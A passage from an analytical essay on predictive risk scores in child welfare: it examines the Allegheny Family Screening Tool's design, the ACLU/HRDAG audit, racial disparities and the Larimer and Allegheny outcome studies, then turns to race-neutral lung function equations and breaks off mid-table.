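3. The tool converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers a twentieth of the developers' test data from 2010 to 2014, so a 20 means that the child's estimate would have been in the top 5%.
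4. The screener sees only the highest score among the children, or a label based on it.

A score of 20 is therefore a rank, and it does not mean that a removal is nearly certain. In the test data, about 55% of the referrals scored 20 led to a removal.

If the highest score is 18 or more and the household has a child under 16, the screener sees "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software selects an investigation by default. If the highest score is 12 or less and every child is at least 7, the default is to dismiss the report (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). Supervisors can override either default, and often do. From December 2016 to November 2018, staff accepted 61% of the default decisions to investigate. Investigators never see the score.

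### How AUC chose the features

The researchers tested a slightly updated form of Version 2, which replaced the original model in late 2018. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes how the developers built Version 2. The county's data had about 800 variables, from which the developers drew 451 candidate features, according to the report. The final model gives weight to 126 of these features, including the child's age, past referrals, a parent's recent months in the county jail, and whether the mother smoked before pregnancy.

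The developers didn't pick these 126 by hand. They used LASSO, a form of logistic regression that chooses the weights that minimise

−log-likelihood + λ × (sum of the absolute weights)

Any nonzero weight adds to the penalty, so a feature that barely helps prediction gets a weight of exactly zero and drops out. A larger λ removes more features. The developers calculated a cross-validated AUC on the training data for each candidate λ, then chose the largest λ whose AUC was within one standard error of the best.

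That rule trades a little AUC for a simpler model. One standard error was about 0.004, by a rough calculation from the amount of training data, so the developers had already accepted a loss of about that size.

More features did not automatically help, either. Ordinary logistic regression, without LASSO's penalty, had an AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.76 for LASSO, probably because it fitted chance patterns in the training data.

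The first version's AUC of 0.77 to 0.78 was too high. The developers had put some children in the training set and their siblings in the test set, so the model was partly tested on families from its training data. For Version 2, they kept all the children on a referral in the same set.

### The audit

According to *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023), by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) looked into the tool after the Department of Justice became concerned that it was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities. The ACLU asked HRDAG, a nonprofit organisation of statisticians, to help analyse it. The two organisations published their audit in June 2023 as the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*.

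The county gave the auditors the model's weights, three months of live scores from early 2021, and nearly the same 2010–2014 records that the developers had used. About 70% of the investigated referrals were marked as training data and the rest as test data. The auditors repeated the developers' procedure, first with all the features and then without each contested group of features. Because they removed the features before training, LASSO could select other features in their place.

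| Records removed | AUC on the test data | Fall in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.739 | |
| Juvenile probation | 0.737 | 0.002 |
| "Ever in" features | 0.737 | 0.002 |
| Behavioural health | | under 0.01 |
| All three | | under 0.01 |

The "ever in" features record whether someone has been in a county system, such as the jail, at any time in the past. Behavioural health here covers mental health and addiction services.

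The developers' test set had 13,577 records, and their ratio of negatives to positives implies that about 2,500 of those children were later removed from home. In a test set like this, AUC could fall by 0.002 if, for example, five of the 2,500 dropped from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and some or all of the fall could be chance. If the two models' AUCs have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of the difference is also about 0.002.

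Other details of the measurement affect AUC more. The auditors' starting AUC of 0.739 is 0.021 below the 0.760 that the developers reported. That gap is ten times the loss from removing probation records. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool in another county, cites a 2019 internal county report that put Allegheny's AUC at 0.72.

The same experiment suggests why the losses are so small. Its tool had an AUC of 0.76 and got most of its predictive power from one kind of record, the household's past contact with child protection. If that is also true in Allegheny, a family with a child on probation will often have earlier referrals too, and these can provide much of the same predictive information.

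### Who carried the probation mark

In the county's data, 27% of Black households had a member with a juvenile probation record, compared with 9% of other households. Black households made up 69% of the households with such a record. These figures imply that about one in six referred households had one. The ACLU counts a household as Black if the county recorded at least one person on the referral as Black, and counts a household again each time someone reports it.

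The tool labelled most of these households high risk. Removing the probation records cut that share by "over 10%", which could mean ten percentage points or a tenth of the original share. Out of 1,000 referrals, about 167 would involve one of these households. At least 17 of them would lose the label if the figure means percentage points, or at least eight if it means a tenth of the share, assuming that more than half had the label originally.

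Removing the probation, health and benefits records lowered AUC by 0.002, and the county would no longer investigate perhaps one or two in every 100 households by default. As with Johndrow and Lum's adjusted features, the changes partly cancel out in AUC because scores fall both for children whom a judge later removes from home and for children who stay.

Removing the records might not reduce the number of investigations. If the county divided the new scores into twentieths again, 15% of the children in the test data would still score 18 or more. Other families would replace those whose scores fell below 18, so the audit's case depends on the view that a probation record is a worse reason for an investigation than whatever replaces it.

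Behavioural health records raise a different problem because they come only from public services. A parent who gets treatment for depression through a public programme appears in them, while one who pays a private therapist probably doesn't. The tested version used three features from these records: whether the child had any history in them, whether the alleged perpetrator did, and how long ago a parent last used a service.

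The auditors found several people in the data whose features were identical except for the alleged perpetrator's behavioural health history. Those with the history scored 0 to 3 points higher. A three-point increase would raise a child's score from 15 to 18 and make an investigation the default if a child under 16 lives in the home.

### Same AUC, different families

Machine learning researchers use the term "model multiplicity" for a situation in which several models predict about equally well but treat individuals differently. The developers ran into it themselves when they tried other algorithms on the same data. Vaithianathan and colleagues give these results for the test data:

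| Model | AUC | Referrals labelled high risk | Labelled referrals with a later removal | Referrals with a later removal that got the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 0.760 | 23.8% | 47.6% | 53.7% |
| Random forest | 0.763 | 25.1% | 47.6% | 56.6% |
| XGBoost | 0.758 | 26.2% | 46.2% | 57.4% |

The AUCs are within 0.005 of each other, well inside the margin of error, but the models label different families. In every 1,000 referrals, XGBoost would label 24 more households than LASSO and identify about eight more of the households that later had a child removed. At least 24 households would therefore have a label that depends on the choice of model, and the number could be much larger, because LASSO may label some households that XGBoost does not.

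Choosing between them requires a value judgment about whether finding eight more families in which a child will be removed is worth investigating 16 more in which none will be.

The developers chose LASSO partly because a simple set of weights is easier to maintain and debug, and partly because the high-risk label separated children about equally well in both racial groups. These are sensible reasons, but neither is about overall accuracy. The ACLU argues that if developers can choose a model for such reasons, they could also choose to leave out probation records or give families a better chance of contesting a score, which makes the decision one of policy.

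It's hard to disagree with this after seeing how the developers used that freedom. However, the audit's figures don't show that the models with and without probation records are equally good at finding children in danger. To judge that, we would also need to know how many of the children later removed from home drop below a score of 18 when those records are left out.

### One score for the whole household

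The developers' AUC of 0.760 measures how well the tool ranks individual children, but the county acts on households. In the audit's example, a family has children aged 5, 10 and 15, with scores of 5, 10 and 18. The call was about the five-year-old, but the tool uses the highest score, so the whole family gets the high-risk label because of the teenager.

Taking the maximum score among a household's children pushes scores up. By design, 15% of children in the test data score 18 or more, but 24% of referrals got the high-risk label under Version 2's rules. If siblings' scores were unrelated, a one-child household would have a 15% chance of reaching 18 and a three-child household would have a 39% chance. Real siblings share many features, so the effect is weaker, but large families still get more chances to be labelled.

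The household rule also changes how scores differ by race. When each child keeps their own score, the audit found similar shares of Black and non-Black families at every score except 1 and 20. Under the household rule, 33% of Black households were classified as high risk, compared with 20% of other households. Household size doesn't explain the gap, since Black households also scored higher than other households of the same size.

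These results are simulated. Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues explain in a summary of the audit that they applied the tool to referrals made before the county adopted it. The results therefore don't measure how screeners and supervisors responded to real scores.

A small example shows how the unit of measurement can affect AUC. Suppose there are three families:

- The Adams family has one child, who scores 15 and is later removed.
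- The Baker family has three children, who score 5, 6 and 18 and all stay at home.
- The Clark family has one child, who scores 8 and stays at home.

Among the children, the removed child ranks above three of the four others, so the AUC is 0.75. When households are compared by their highest score, the Adams family ranks above the Clarks but below the Bakers, so the AUC is 0.5. The two younger Baker children raise the first AUC, but their low scores don't affect what the screener sees.

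The auditors measured the tool in six ways, varying the score (the child's own, the household's highest, the alleged victim's, or the protocol label) and the outcome (whether that child was removed, or any child in the household). The tool often looked best when they measured it by individual child, as the developers had. With household scores or protocol labels, they sometimes found lower AUCs, higher false positive rates and larger racial gaps.

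The developers reported AUCs of 0.744 for Black children and 0.774 for other children, and said the tool predicted outcomes slightly better for the second group. The auditors also used xAUC, which compares positives from one group with negatives from another. By this measure, performance was significantly worse for Black people under all six methods.

### Marks that never expire

A parent who once spent a night in the county jail carries the "ever in" mark for good, even if the charge was dropped. The same goes for juvenile probation. The ACLU objects that families can do nothing to lower this part of their score, and it found large racial differences in who has the marks:

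| Someone on the referral has ever been | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| On juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| In the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Eligible for certain public benefits | 97% | 80% |

If 97% of Black households and 80% of others have points added for a benefits record, the effect is much like subtracting points from the 3% of Black households and 20% of others without one.

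Bigger households are more likely to include someone with a probation, health or benefits record, and the rule of using the highest score adds to the effect. Among referrals with five or more people on record, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of other households. Removing the "ever in" features narrowed this gap from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points, a fairly small improvement, but lowered AUC by only 0.002.

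The small drop in AUC makes sense, because Version 2 also counts the months people spent in jail or on probation in the last one to three years, and those counts remain when the permanent marks are removed. A parent released from jail last month would still have points added for it, but one released ten years ago would not.

It is less clear what the audit shows about benefits records. Vaithianathan and colleagues list them as a source that Version 2 no longer used, but the audit describes only some benefits features as excluded. The developers removed benefits data because the format of the records had changed and no longer matched the data behind the first version, not for reasons of fairness. They dropped most of the behavioural health fields for a similar reason and planned to bring them back. Version 3, which was in use when the audit appeared, again includes features based on diagnoses.

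Removing benefits records also leaves other signs of poverty in the model. Version 2 gives weight to the local poverty rate, the mother's education and whether Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, paid for the child's birth. A family that has never received welfare payments could still get a higher or lower score because of any of these.

### Why the county wanted more data

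Before the tool was introduced, screeners already had access to most of these records and had to review the relevant ones before making a decision. But *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) notes that each case had hundreds of data elements, which made them hard to use systematically. Allegheny County DHS reports that screeners sent investigators to almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. These risk levels are the model's own estimates, so the comparison somewhat favours the model, but it still suggests that decisions were inconsistent.

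This history slightly weakens the case for removing features. If the county deletes probation records from the model, screeners can still look them up and may give them more weight than the model did. A model at least applies the same weight to the records for every family, and outsiders can test it.

The county also argues that the usual alternative, a checklist that staff fill in by hand, is worse. In California, researchers compared a statistical model with the checklist already in use there. Of the children in the model's top 7%, 74.9% went into foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group that the checklist rated highest. The California model used only child protection records, so the result supports using a model but doesn't show that the model needs data from jails or clinics.

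According to Allegheny County DHS, the ethics review that the county commissioned concluded that *not* using the most accurate measure would raise ethical issues. This is a serious argument against using a checklist that misses many of the children who end up in care, but a much weaker one against using the same model without probation records, since the difference in AUC is 0.002 and may be zero.

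The county held six public meetings about the project. According to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), attendees asked whether the tool would collect new data about families, and presenters answered that it used only data the county already collected and owned. This addresses a concern about surveillance, but owning a record does not by itself justify counting it against a family. The county's process evaluation named service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge as outside parties, but not parents who had been through an investigation.

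The ACLU asked the county twice in early 2023 to comment on its findings and had received no comments when it published them. In its 2024 review of the research, the county responds to the charge of racial bias by citing studies that found racial gaps in investigations had narrowed after the tool came into use.

### Predicting what the agency will do

All the AUCs above measure how well the model predicts removal from home. On its website, Allegheny County DHS describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm. Removal is an imperfect measure of harm because a child can suffer harm that nobody discovers, and a judge can order a removal that another judge would have refused. If the agency watches some families more closely, their children are more likely to be removed for the same treatment at home, and features that identify those families will improve AUC.

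Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' result about proxy labels might apply here. Leaving out a feature helps when, among otherwise similar families, the feature is associated with more removals but less actual harm. Behavioural health treatment could plausibly fit this pattern. A depressed parent who is getting help may be safer for a child than one who isn't, yet more visible to the professionals who report families. It's harder to make that case for juvenile probation, which may be associated with both more removals and more harm.

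The developers took the problem seriously and compared the scores with records from the hospital that most of the county's children use. This table shows how many times higher the odds of a later hospital visit were after a high-risk referral than after other referrals:

| Reason for the visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
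| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The first three rows are good evidence that the scores reflect more than the agency's habits. They also show that the high-risk label is a weaker sign of injury for Black children than for others.

Vaithianathan and colleagues used cancer as a placebo test, since a model of maltreatment shouldn't predict it. They conclude that the tool passed, and the link between the score and cancer isn't statistically significant for all children together. Among non-Black children, however, it is significant (95% interval 1.16 to 2.43) and about as strong as the link with injuries from abuse. This may be chance, or the score may partly reflect poor health or how often a family uses the hospital.

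The audit also identifies the risk of a feedback loop. A high score makes an investigation more likely, and an investigation makes a removal more likely, so the tool can help cause the outcome it predicts. Hiding the score from investigators reduces this effect but can't eliminate it, because some of those investigations would never have started without the score. The loop can't have affected Version 2's training data or the audit's retraining results, since the developers stopped recording outcomes on 31 July 2016, just before the county began using the tool. Any model trained on more recent referrals will learn partly from cases that the county investigated because of an earlier score.

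## What the child-welfare scores changed for families in Allegheny and Larimer counties

The audit of Allegheny's tool and the developers' own tests both applied scores to old records. Tests of that kind can't show whether using the tool makes children safer or changes which families the county investigates. To find out, researchers need to compare families whose cases staff decided with the scores to families whose cases staff decided without them.

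### Why AUC doesn't give the effect

A score makes a difference to a family only if it changes what staff do. Suppose it leads an agency to investigate some children it would otherwise have left alone, and to leave alone others it would have investigated. The number of injuries this prevents is

(children newly investigated × chance that an investigation prevents an injury to them) − (children no longer investigated × the same chance for them)

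If an agency moves 50 investigations from low-scoring children to high-scoring ones, and an investigation prevents an injury to one in ten high scorers and one in 50 low scorers, the move prevents 5 − 1 = 4 additional injuries. But the agency often already knows high-scoring families well. In Larimer County, Colorado, 30% of the children with the top score had been investigated within the previous year. The move prevents no additional injuries if another investigation helps such children no more than it helps low scorers, and no investigations move if staff ignore the score.

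The AUC is the same in all of these cases, so a system can be accurate and still have no measured benefit, as happened with Wisconsin's school dropout warnings.

### What staff did with the scores

Staff in Allegheny rejected many of the tool's default decisions to investigate. A 2024 research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes interviews in which call screeners said they didn't know what data went into a score. Some reran the tool with slightly different details to find out. Some also felt pressure to follow the score, or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required.

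In the tool's first year, a glitch showed screeners the wrong score for some referrals. Their decisions matched the correct scores, which they couldn't see, better than the scores they were shown. Screeners had heard the allegations and could look up most of the same records, which helps explain the result. A study whose abstract appears on the aggregator Talking Machines also found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), which examined a hotline with a glitch of this kind, found no evidence that experienced workers were better at compensating for the errors.

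The glitch wasn't a hard test of whether staff catch wrong scores. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, note that it affected only a small fraction of referrals and that the wrong scores were generally close to the right ones. Nobody knows whether staff would catch a large error.

### Allegheny before and after the tool

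That paper mainly estimates how the tool changed racial gaps. It covers 79,725 referrals from January 2010 to September 2019, all of which staff could choose whether to investigate. A referral counts as Black if it lists at least one Black child, and as white if it lists a white child and no Black children. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they built the tool under contract to the county and still work with it.

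Before the tool, staff investigated Black referrals 10.9 percentage points more often than white ones. Afterwards the gap was 7.6 points, as the investigation rate fell by about 4 points for Black referrals and by less than 1 point for white ones. Among referrals with similar allegations and the same score, the gap fell from 6.4 points to 3.3.

Attributing this change to the tool assumes that the two rates would have moved in parallel without it. Rittenhouse and colleagues say that, as far as they know, the tool's start date was unrelated to any other change in how the county screened referrals. But *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), which the county commissioned, lists several policy changes introduced alongside the tool. For example, the county had required a home visit before dismissing a report about a household with a child under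 7, and it lowered that age to 4.

The same evaluation found that investigation rates were already falling before the tool arrived, and falling faster for Black children. The tool largely halted the decline, most noticeably for Black children. If the earlier trend had continued, the racial gap might have narrowed anyway. However, that trend is based on only 19 months of data. Rittenhouse and colleagues use data going back to 2010 and find no consistent trend in the gap before the tool, though it dropped sharply in 2016 and then partly reopened. The gap almost certainly narrowed around the time the tool arrived, but how much the tool contributed is less certain.

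For removals from home, there is a comparison group: reports of abuse, which the county must investigate whatever the score. The calculation compares how much the Black-white gap in removals within three months changed in each group:

| | Gap before the tool | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Staff saw the score and chose | 3.5 points | −1.8 points |
| The law required an investigation | 2.6 points | −0.1 points |
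| Difference between the two changes | | −1.7 points |

The estimated reduction is 48% of the original 3.5-point gap. This estimate relies on a weaker assumption, that any other policies affecting the removal gap changed it equally in both groups. But it is also less precise, with a 95% interval from a fall of 3.5 points to a rise of 0.1.

### The county's 83%

In its 2024 summary, the county reported that the tool had reduced the investigation gap among the highest-risk referrals by 83%, from 10.6% to 1.8%. Those figures came from a draft written three years earlier. The journal version reports a 65% reduction, from 9.2 percentage points to about 3.2. The county's chart also uses July 2019 to December 2020 as the period after the tool, which includes the first months of the pandemic. The analysis in the journal version ends in September 2019 to exclude those months.

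The figure for removals shrank too. The county said that the tool had closed 73% of the gap. The draft, *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023), gives 70%, and the journal version gives 48%. The first two figures cover only families that the county investigated. The tool affects which families are investigated, so this gap can change just because the mix of families changes. The 48% figure is better because it covers all referrals.

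The gap among high-risk referrals also seems to have closed at least partly because staff investigated more white families rather than fewer Black families. That is an improvement only if the extra investigations helped.

### Did decisions get better?

Rittenhouse and colleagues think they did. These are their figures, converted to numbers per 1,000 referrals:

| Outcome | White, before and after | Black, before and after |
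|---|---|---|
| Not investigated, but a child removed within six months | 15, 12 | 30, 27 |
| Investigated, but no child removed within six months | 370, 356 | 428, 412 |
| Investigated, but no allegation confirmed | 217, 178 | 248, 202 |

All three kinds of apparent mistake became less common in both groups. The drops in the first row, 22% for white referrals and 11% for Black ones, are weaker evidence than they look, because a county that removes fewer children in general will record fewer misses even if its screening is no better. Among the referrals that the law required the county to investigate, removals within six months also fell, by about 25% for white referrals and 20% for Black ones.

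Misses fell only among high-risk referrals, where the default is to investigate. This is some evidence that the tool helped, because a general decline in removals should have reduced misses at other scores as well.

*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), a second county evaluation, compared outcomes under the later version of the tool with those before the county had any tool. The chance of an investigation rose by about 2 percentage points, with nearly all of the increase among families labeled high-risk. Removals within 180 days of an investigation fell by 2.7 points, compared with 1.5 points for cases that the score didn't affect. Racial gaps in screeners' and investigators' own decisions generally narrowed, but some gaps in outcomes over the next 180 days widened. The evaluators warn that they can't fully separate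 the tool's effects from those of surrounding policy changes or COVID-19.

Their 2019 report had also looked at consistency, one of the county's reasons for buying the tool. It found no significant change among the 11 screeners who handled enough calls in both periods, but with so few screeners it could easily have missed a real change.

### The Larimer trial

The evidence from Larimer County is stronger because chance decided which families got a score. The tool there is similar to Allegheny's but has no default decisions. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills describe the trial in *Better Together?* It ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children:

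1. A team of about five social workers met each weekday morning to go through new reports.
2. The first time a household came up, software assigned it at random to the score group or the control group. It stayed there for any later reports.
3. For the score group, the team could look up each child's score from 1 to 20. For the control group, the screen showed no score.
4. The team discussed the case and decided whether to investigate.
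5. The researchers then counted the children's hospital visits anywhere in Colorado, starting 30 days after the household's assignment.

Hospital visits are a much better outcome than removals for this purpose, because the agency doesn't decide them. The results per 1,000 children were:

| Type of hospital visit | Control group | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 543 | −69 (−13%) | 0.112 |
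| Injury | 166 | −34 (−21%) | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 137 | −16 (−12%) | 0.335 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 79 | −34 (−44%) | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | −5 (−34%) | 0.142 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 12 | −2 (−16%) | 0.585 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. All six estimates are in the same direction, but none is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. For injuries, the 95% interval runs from 71 fewer visits per 1,000 children to 3 more. The January 2025 version of *Better Together?* had reported a 29% fall in injuries.

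An index that averages the six outcomes fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is statistically significant (p = 0.046). The researchers had registered the six outcomes in advance, but not this way of combining them. The result for a simple count of visits in any of the categories was not significant (p = 0.10). Overall, the trial is decent evidence that the score did some good, but it leaves the size of the benefit unclear.

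The teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score and, surprisingly, did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see it. With the score, they seem to have chosen better on other grounds. The children they decided not to investigate later had fewer hospital visits related to harm than equivalent children in the control group. When they investigated, they found an injury in about 11% of cases, compared with 6% without the score. Their meeting notes mentioned family structure and timing somewhat more often, and the gains came almost entirely from complicated cases. Grimon and Mills suggest that teams with the score did not have to dig through a family's history and could pay more attention to the new allegation.

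If that is right, the benefit came only indirectly from how well the model ranks children, which is all AUC measures. A slightly worse model might have helped families as much. The researchers can't rule out that just seeing a score, whatever the number, reminded teams to think about a family's history.

They also estimated what would have happened if the 30% of children with the highest scores had been investigated automatically. Under assumptions that favour the score, and for realistic benefits of an investigation, children would have done no better than when the teams made the decisions with the score available. A default like Allegheny's would probably have added little. In the control group, children with a score of 20 whom the teams did not investigate went on to have almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average. With the score available, the figure was 0.1, because the teams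 were already investigating most of the children at such high risk.

Staff reacted differently in Northampton County, where Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo ran a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals (*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*). Supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened. If a model predicts foster care placement, extra placements like these would reinforce the feedback loop that Allegheny's auditors warned about.

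### Group gaps in Larimer

The estimates suggest that the score reduced gaps in harm by 50% to 80% for Black, Hispanic and low-income children and for girls, but none of these reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which came from an error in how a software command handled the data.

The evidence on investigations is more striking but involves very few children. In the control group, Black children with below-median scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores. When the teams had the score, the rates were about the same. The trial included only 170 Black children, and the smallest group in this comparison may have had as few as 23 children, so one child could change its rate by four points. Across all Black children, investigations fell by an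 estimated 13 points, but that estimate is imprecise.

### How both staff and the score can narrow a gap

Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied the same Allegheny tool. They compared the screeners' actual decisions with those the score alone would have produced, and found that staff discretion had reduced the racial disparity. This does not contradict the finding of Rittenhouse and colleagues, who compared the current system with staff working without the score.

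The current system can have a smaller gap than either. Suppose two groups have 100 families each, and 40 families in group A and 20 in group B have high scores.

| Who decides | High scorers investigated, A and B | Low scorers investigated, A and B | All families investigated, A and B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 50%, 40% | 45%, 35% | 47%, 36% | 11 points |
| Staff with the score | 60%, 60% | 35%, 35% | 45%, 40% | 5 points |
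| Score alone | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 40%, 20% | 20 points |

When staff decide without seeing the score, they treat families with the same score differently depending on their group. Using the score alone treats those families identically, but carries the whole difference in scores between the groups into the decisions. Staff who combine the score with their own judgement can avoid most of both problems.

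In Allegheny, the investigation gap was 10.9 points when staff decided alone and about 7.6 points when they also had the score. By the ACLU audit's figures, the gap would have been 13 points if the county had investigated every household labeled high-risk and no others. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the other two, because such a rule would involve far fewer investigations and the audit grouped families a little differently. In Larimer, Grimon and Mills could estimate results for staff alone, the score alone, and staff with the score using the same families. Staff with the score had the smallest gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income, though some of the differences were imprecisely estimated. The score alone would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than staff alone.

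The comparison with staff alone is more disputed. Like Cheng and colleagues, the study on Talking Machines found much smaller disparities than the score alone would have produced, but it found no change from the period before the tool. It's also unclear how much of the gap at a given score is unfair. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* attributes the gap to other differences between the cases, including which families happened to get a wrong score during the glitch.

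### The costs these studies leave out

Each of these designs compares two groups, so it cannot detect an effect that is the same in both. If the tool made Black and white parents in Allegheny equally afraid of the county, the comparison between them would show no effect. In Larimer, families in both groups lived in the same county and had heard the same things about the tool. Many families whom the teams decided not to investigate never learned that anyone had reported them. A randomised trial within one county can measure how a score affects individual cases, but not how the system affects the community as a whole.

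Investigations that find nothing are the easiest harm to count. In Allegheny, even after the county adopted the tool, about one in five referrals led to an investigation that confirmed no allegation. Among the highest-risk referrals, investigations that didn't end in a child's removal from home became more common. The 2023 evaluation also found that the share of investigated families the county accepted for services fell by 8 percentage points, although it also fell in cases the score didn't affect.

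An investigation may help a child even when it doesn't confirm maltreatment. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) compared children just above the threshold for a default investigation with otherwise very similar children just below it. Those just above had fewer injuries and more preventive health care over the next two months, but their parents were more likely to go to jail. The study also mentions stress and distrust as further harms, though two months is too short to show how either develops.

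None of these studies measures whether parents avoid services out of fear. The worry is reasonable in Allegheny, where versions of the model have used records of publicly funded mental health and addiction treatment. A parent who knows this has a reason to put off getting help, and children could suffer for it without anyone reporting the family. There is no estimate of how often this happens, so we can't assume that the harm is either large or negligible.

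The Associated Press reported that neither families nor their lawyers are allowed to know the scores. A parent therefore can't point out that a record behind a score is wrong or belongs to someone else, which makes the county's own checks for errors more important.

### What 35 people said, and the county's reply

Stapleton and colleagues (2022) held seven discussion groups about predictive models in child welfare, with 35 participants. They included parents, lawyers, social workers and managers of nonprofit agencies. According to the county's summary, most of what they said was negative:

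- The models seem to widen surveillance and make agencies more punitive than supportive.
- They perpetuate existing bias and racism.
- They should not use demographic factors or ZIP codes.
- The money would do more good if families received it directly.
- Affected families should have more say in how agencies use such tools.

The county replied that these concerns "did not appear justified". It pointed out that the researchers hadn't shown participants the evidence that tools like Allegheny's reduce racial gaps, and that some of the comments were about the child welfare system in general.

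The first point is fair as far as bias goes, although the evidence the county had in mind included the 83% figure that later became 65%. It doesn't answer the other objections, because the racial gap could shrink while surveillance of everyone increased, and a smaller gap doesn't show whether the money would do more good as cash. The second point is weaker, because a parent who fears the agency will reasonably fear a tool that helps it decide whom to investigate.

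The thirty-five people in the discussion groups identified harms worth measuring, but the county's evaluations measured few of them. The discussions can't show how common the participants' views are.

### An account a county could keep

Most of these costs are measurable. A county could publish something like this every year, broken down by race and income:

| Item | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|
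| Harm to children left alone | Injury visits per 1,000 children not investigated | Hospital records |
| Investigations that lead to nothing | Families per 1,000 referrals with no confirmed allegation and no services | Case records |
| Intrusion | Days under investigation and interviews per family | Case records |
| Separation | Nights in foster care per 1,000 children referred | Placement records |
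| Overrides | Share of default decisions rejected, and later injuries in those cases | Software logs |
| Wrong scores | Errors per 1,000 referrals, and decisions that followed them | Monthly rescoring |
| Avoided help | Parents starting treatment per 1,000 eligible | Public health records |
| Trust | Share of parents who would ask the county for help | Yearly survey |
| Surveillance | People whose records the tool reads per referral | Software logs |
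| Money | Dollars per year | Budget |

The tool's cost is probably the smallest problem. Larimer paid about $280,000 over two years and $15,000 a year after that. Grimon and Mills estimate that the tool saved the public around $1.25 million, assuming it spared about 20 children from maltreatment and saved $62,500 per child. Their estimate doesn't include anything an investigated family loses.

A county could compare the first four items with and without a score by assigning households at random, as Larimer did. Measuring trust and whether families avoid seeking help requires a comparison between places, such as counties that start using a tool in different years. The items shouldn't be combined into a single number unless someone has decided how many fruitless investigations are worth one prevented injury, and parents who have been investigated should have a say in that decision.

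The same records would help Allegheny decide whether to drop probation records from its model. The county could randomly assign households to be scored by a model with or without probation records, then compare injuries among children whose families it did not investigate. Detecting a small difference would require a very large trial, but the trial would measure injuries, which the county can weigh against the number of families it investigates.

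## Taking race out of medical models: lung function and cancer recurrence

Developers of criminal justice tools leave race out, but many medical models have included it as an input. In the past few years, hospitals and medical societies have removed it from standard tests of kidney and lung function and from a leading calculator of heart risk. These changes let researchers compare versions of the same model with and without race. Deaths and cancer diagnoses are also more reliable labels than arrests or removals from home.

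### Lung function: similar AUC, millions of new classifications

A spirometer measures how much air a person can breathe out. Doctors compare the result with the value an equation predicts for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. The older equation, GLI-2012, also uses race, and it predicts a lower value for a Black person than for an otherwise similar white person. Its 2022 replacement, GLI-Global, predicts roughly the average across racial groups.

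Suppose a Black veteran breathes out 2.6 litres in the first second. If the race-based equation predicts 3.5 litres, his result is 74% of normal, which qualifies him for a 10% disability rating from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). If the race-neutral equation predicts 3.8 litres, the same breath is 68% of normal and qualifies him for a 30% rating.

Madhusoodanan, in *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*, describes a 2024 study in which James Diao and colleagues estimated the effects of the switch. They used records from about 369,000 people in the United States and Britain, and first checked how well each equation's results predicted illness and death:

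| Outcome | AUC, race-based | AUC, race-neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Shortness of breath on exertion | 0.634 | 0.632 |
| Hospital stay in the past year | 0.573 | 0.584 |
| New chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) within 10 years | 0.786 | 0.792 |
| Death from any cause within 10 years | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| Death within 45 days on the transplant waiting list | 0.573 | 0.564 |

No difference was much larger than 0.01 in either direction. Within one racial group, the switch is close to multiplying everyone's result by the same number, which barely changes their order, so only comparisons between people of different races can change much.

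The classifications changed far more, because doctors and agencies use fixed cutoffs. Diao's team projected these changes for the 249 million Americans aged 6 to 79 who can do the test properly:

| Net change under the race-neutral equation | Black | White | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-obstructive breathing impairment | +2.34 million | −5.37 million | −1.37 million |
| Moderate to severe COPD | +428,000 | −1.10 million | −85,000 |
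| Moderate to severe impairment for work compensation | +638,000 | −938,000 | −38,000 |
| Unfit for firefighting | +754,000 | −1.27 million | −181,000 |
| VA disability payments per year | +$1.10 billion | −$0.52 billion | −$0.05 billion |

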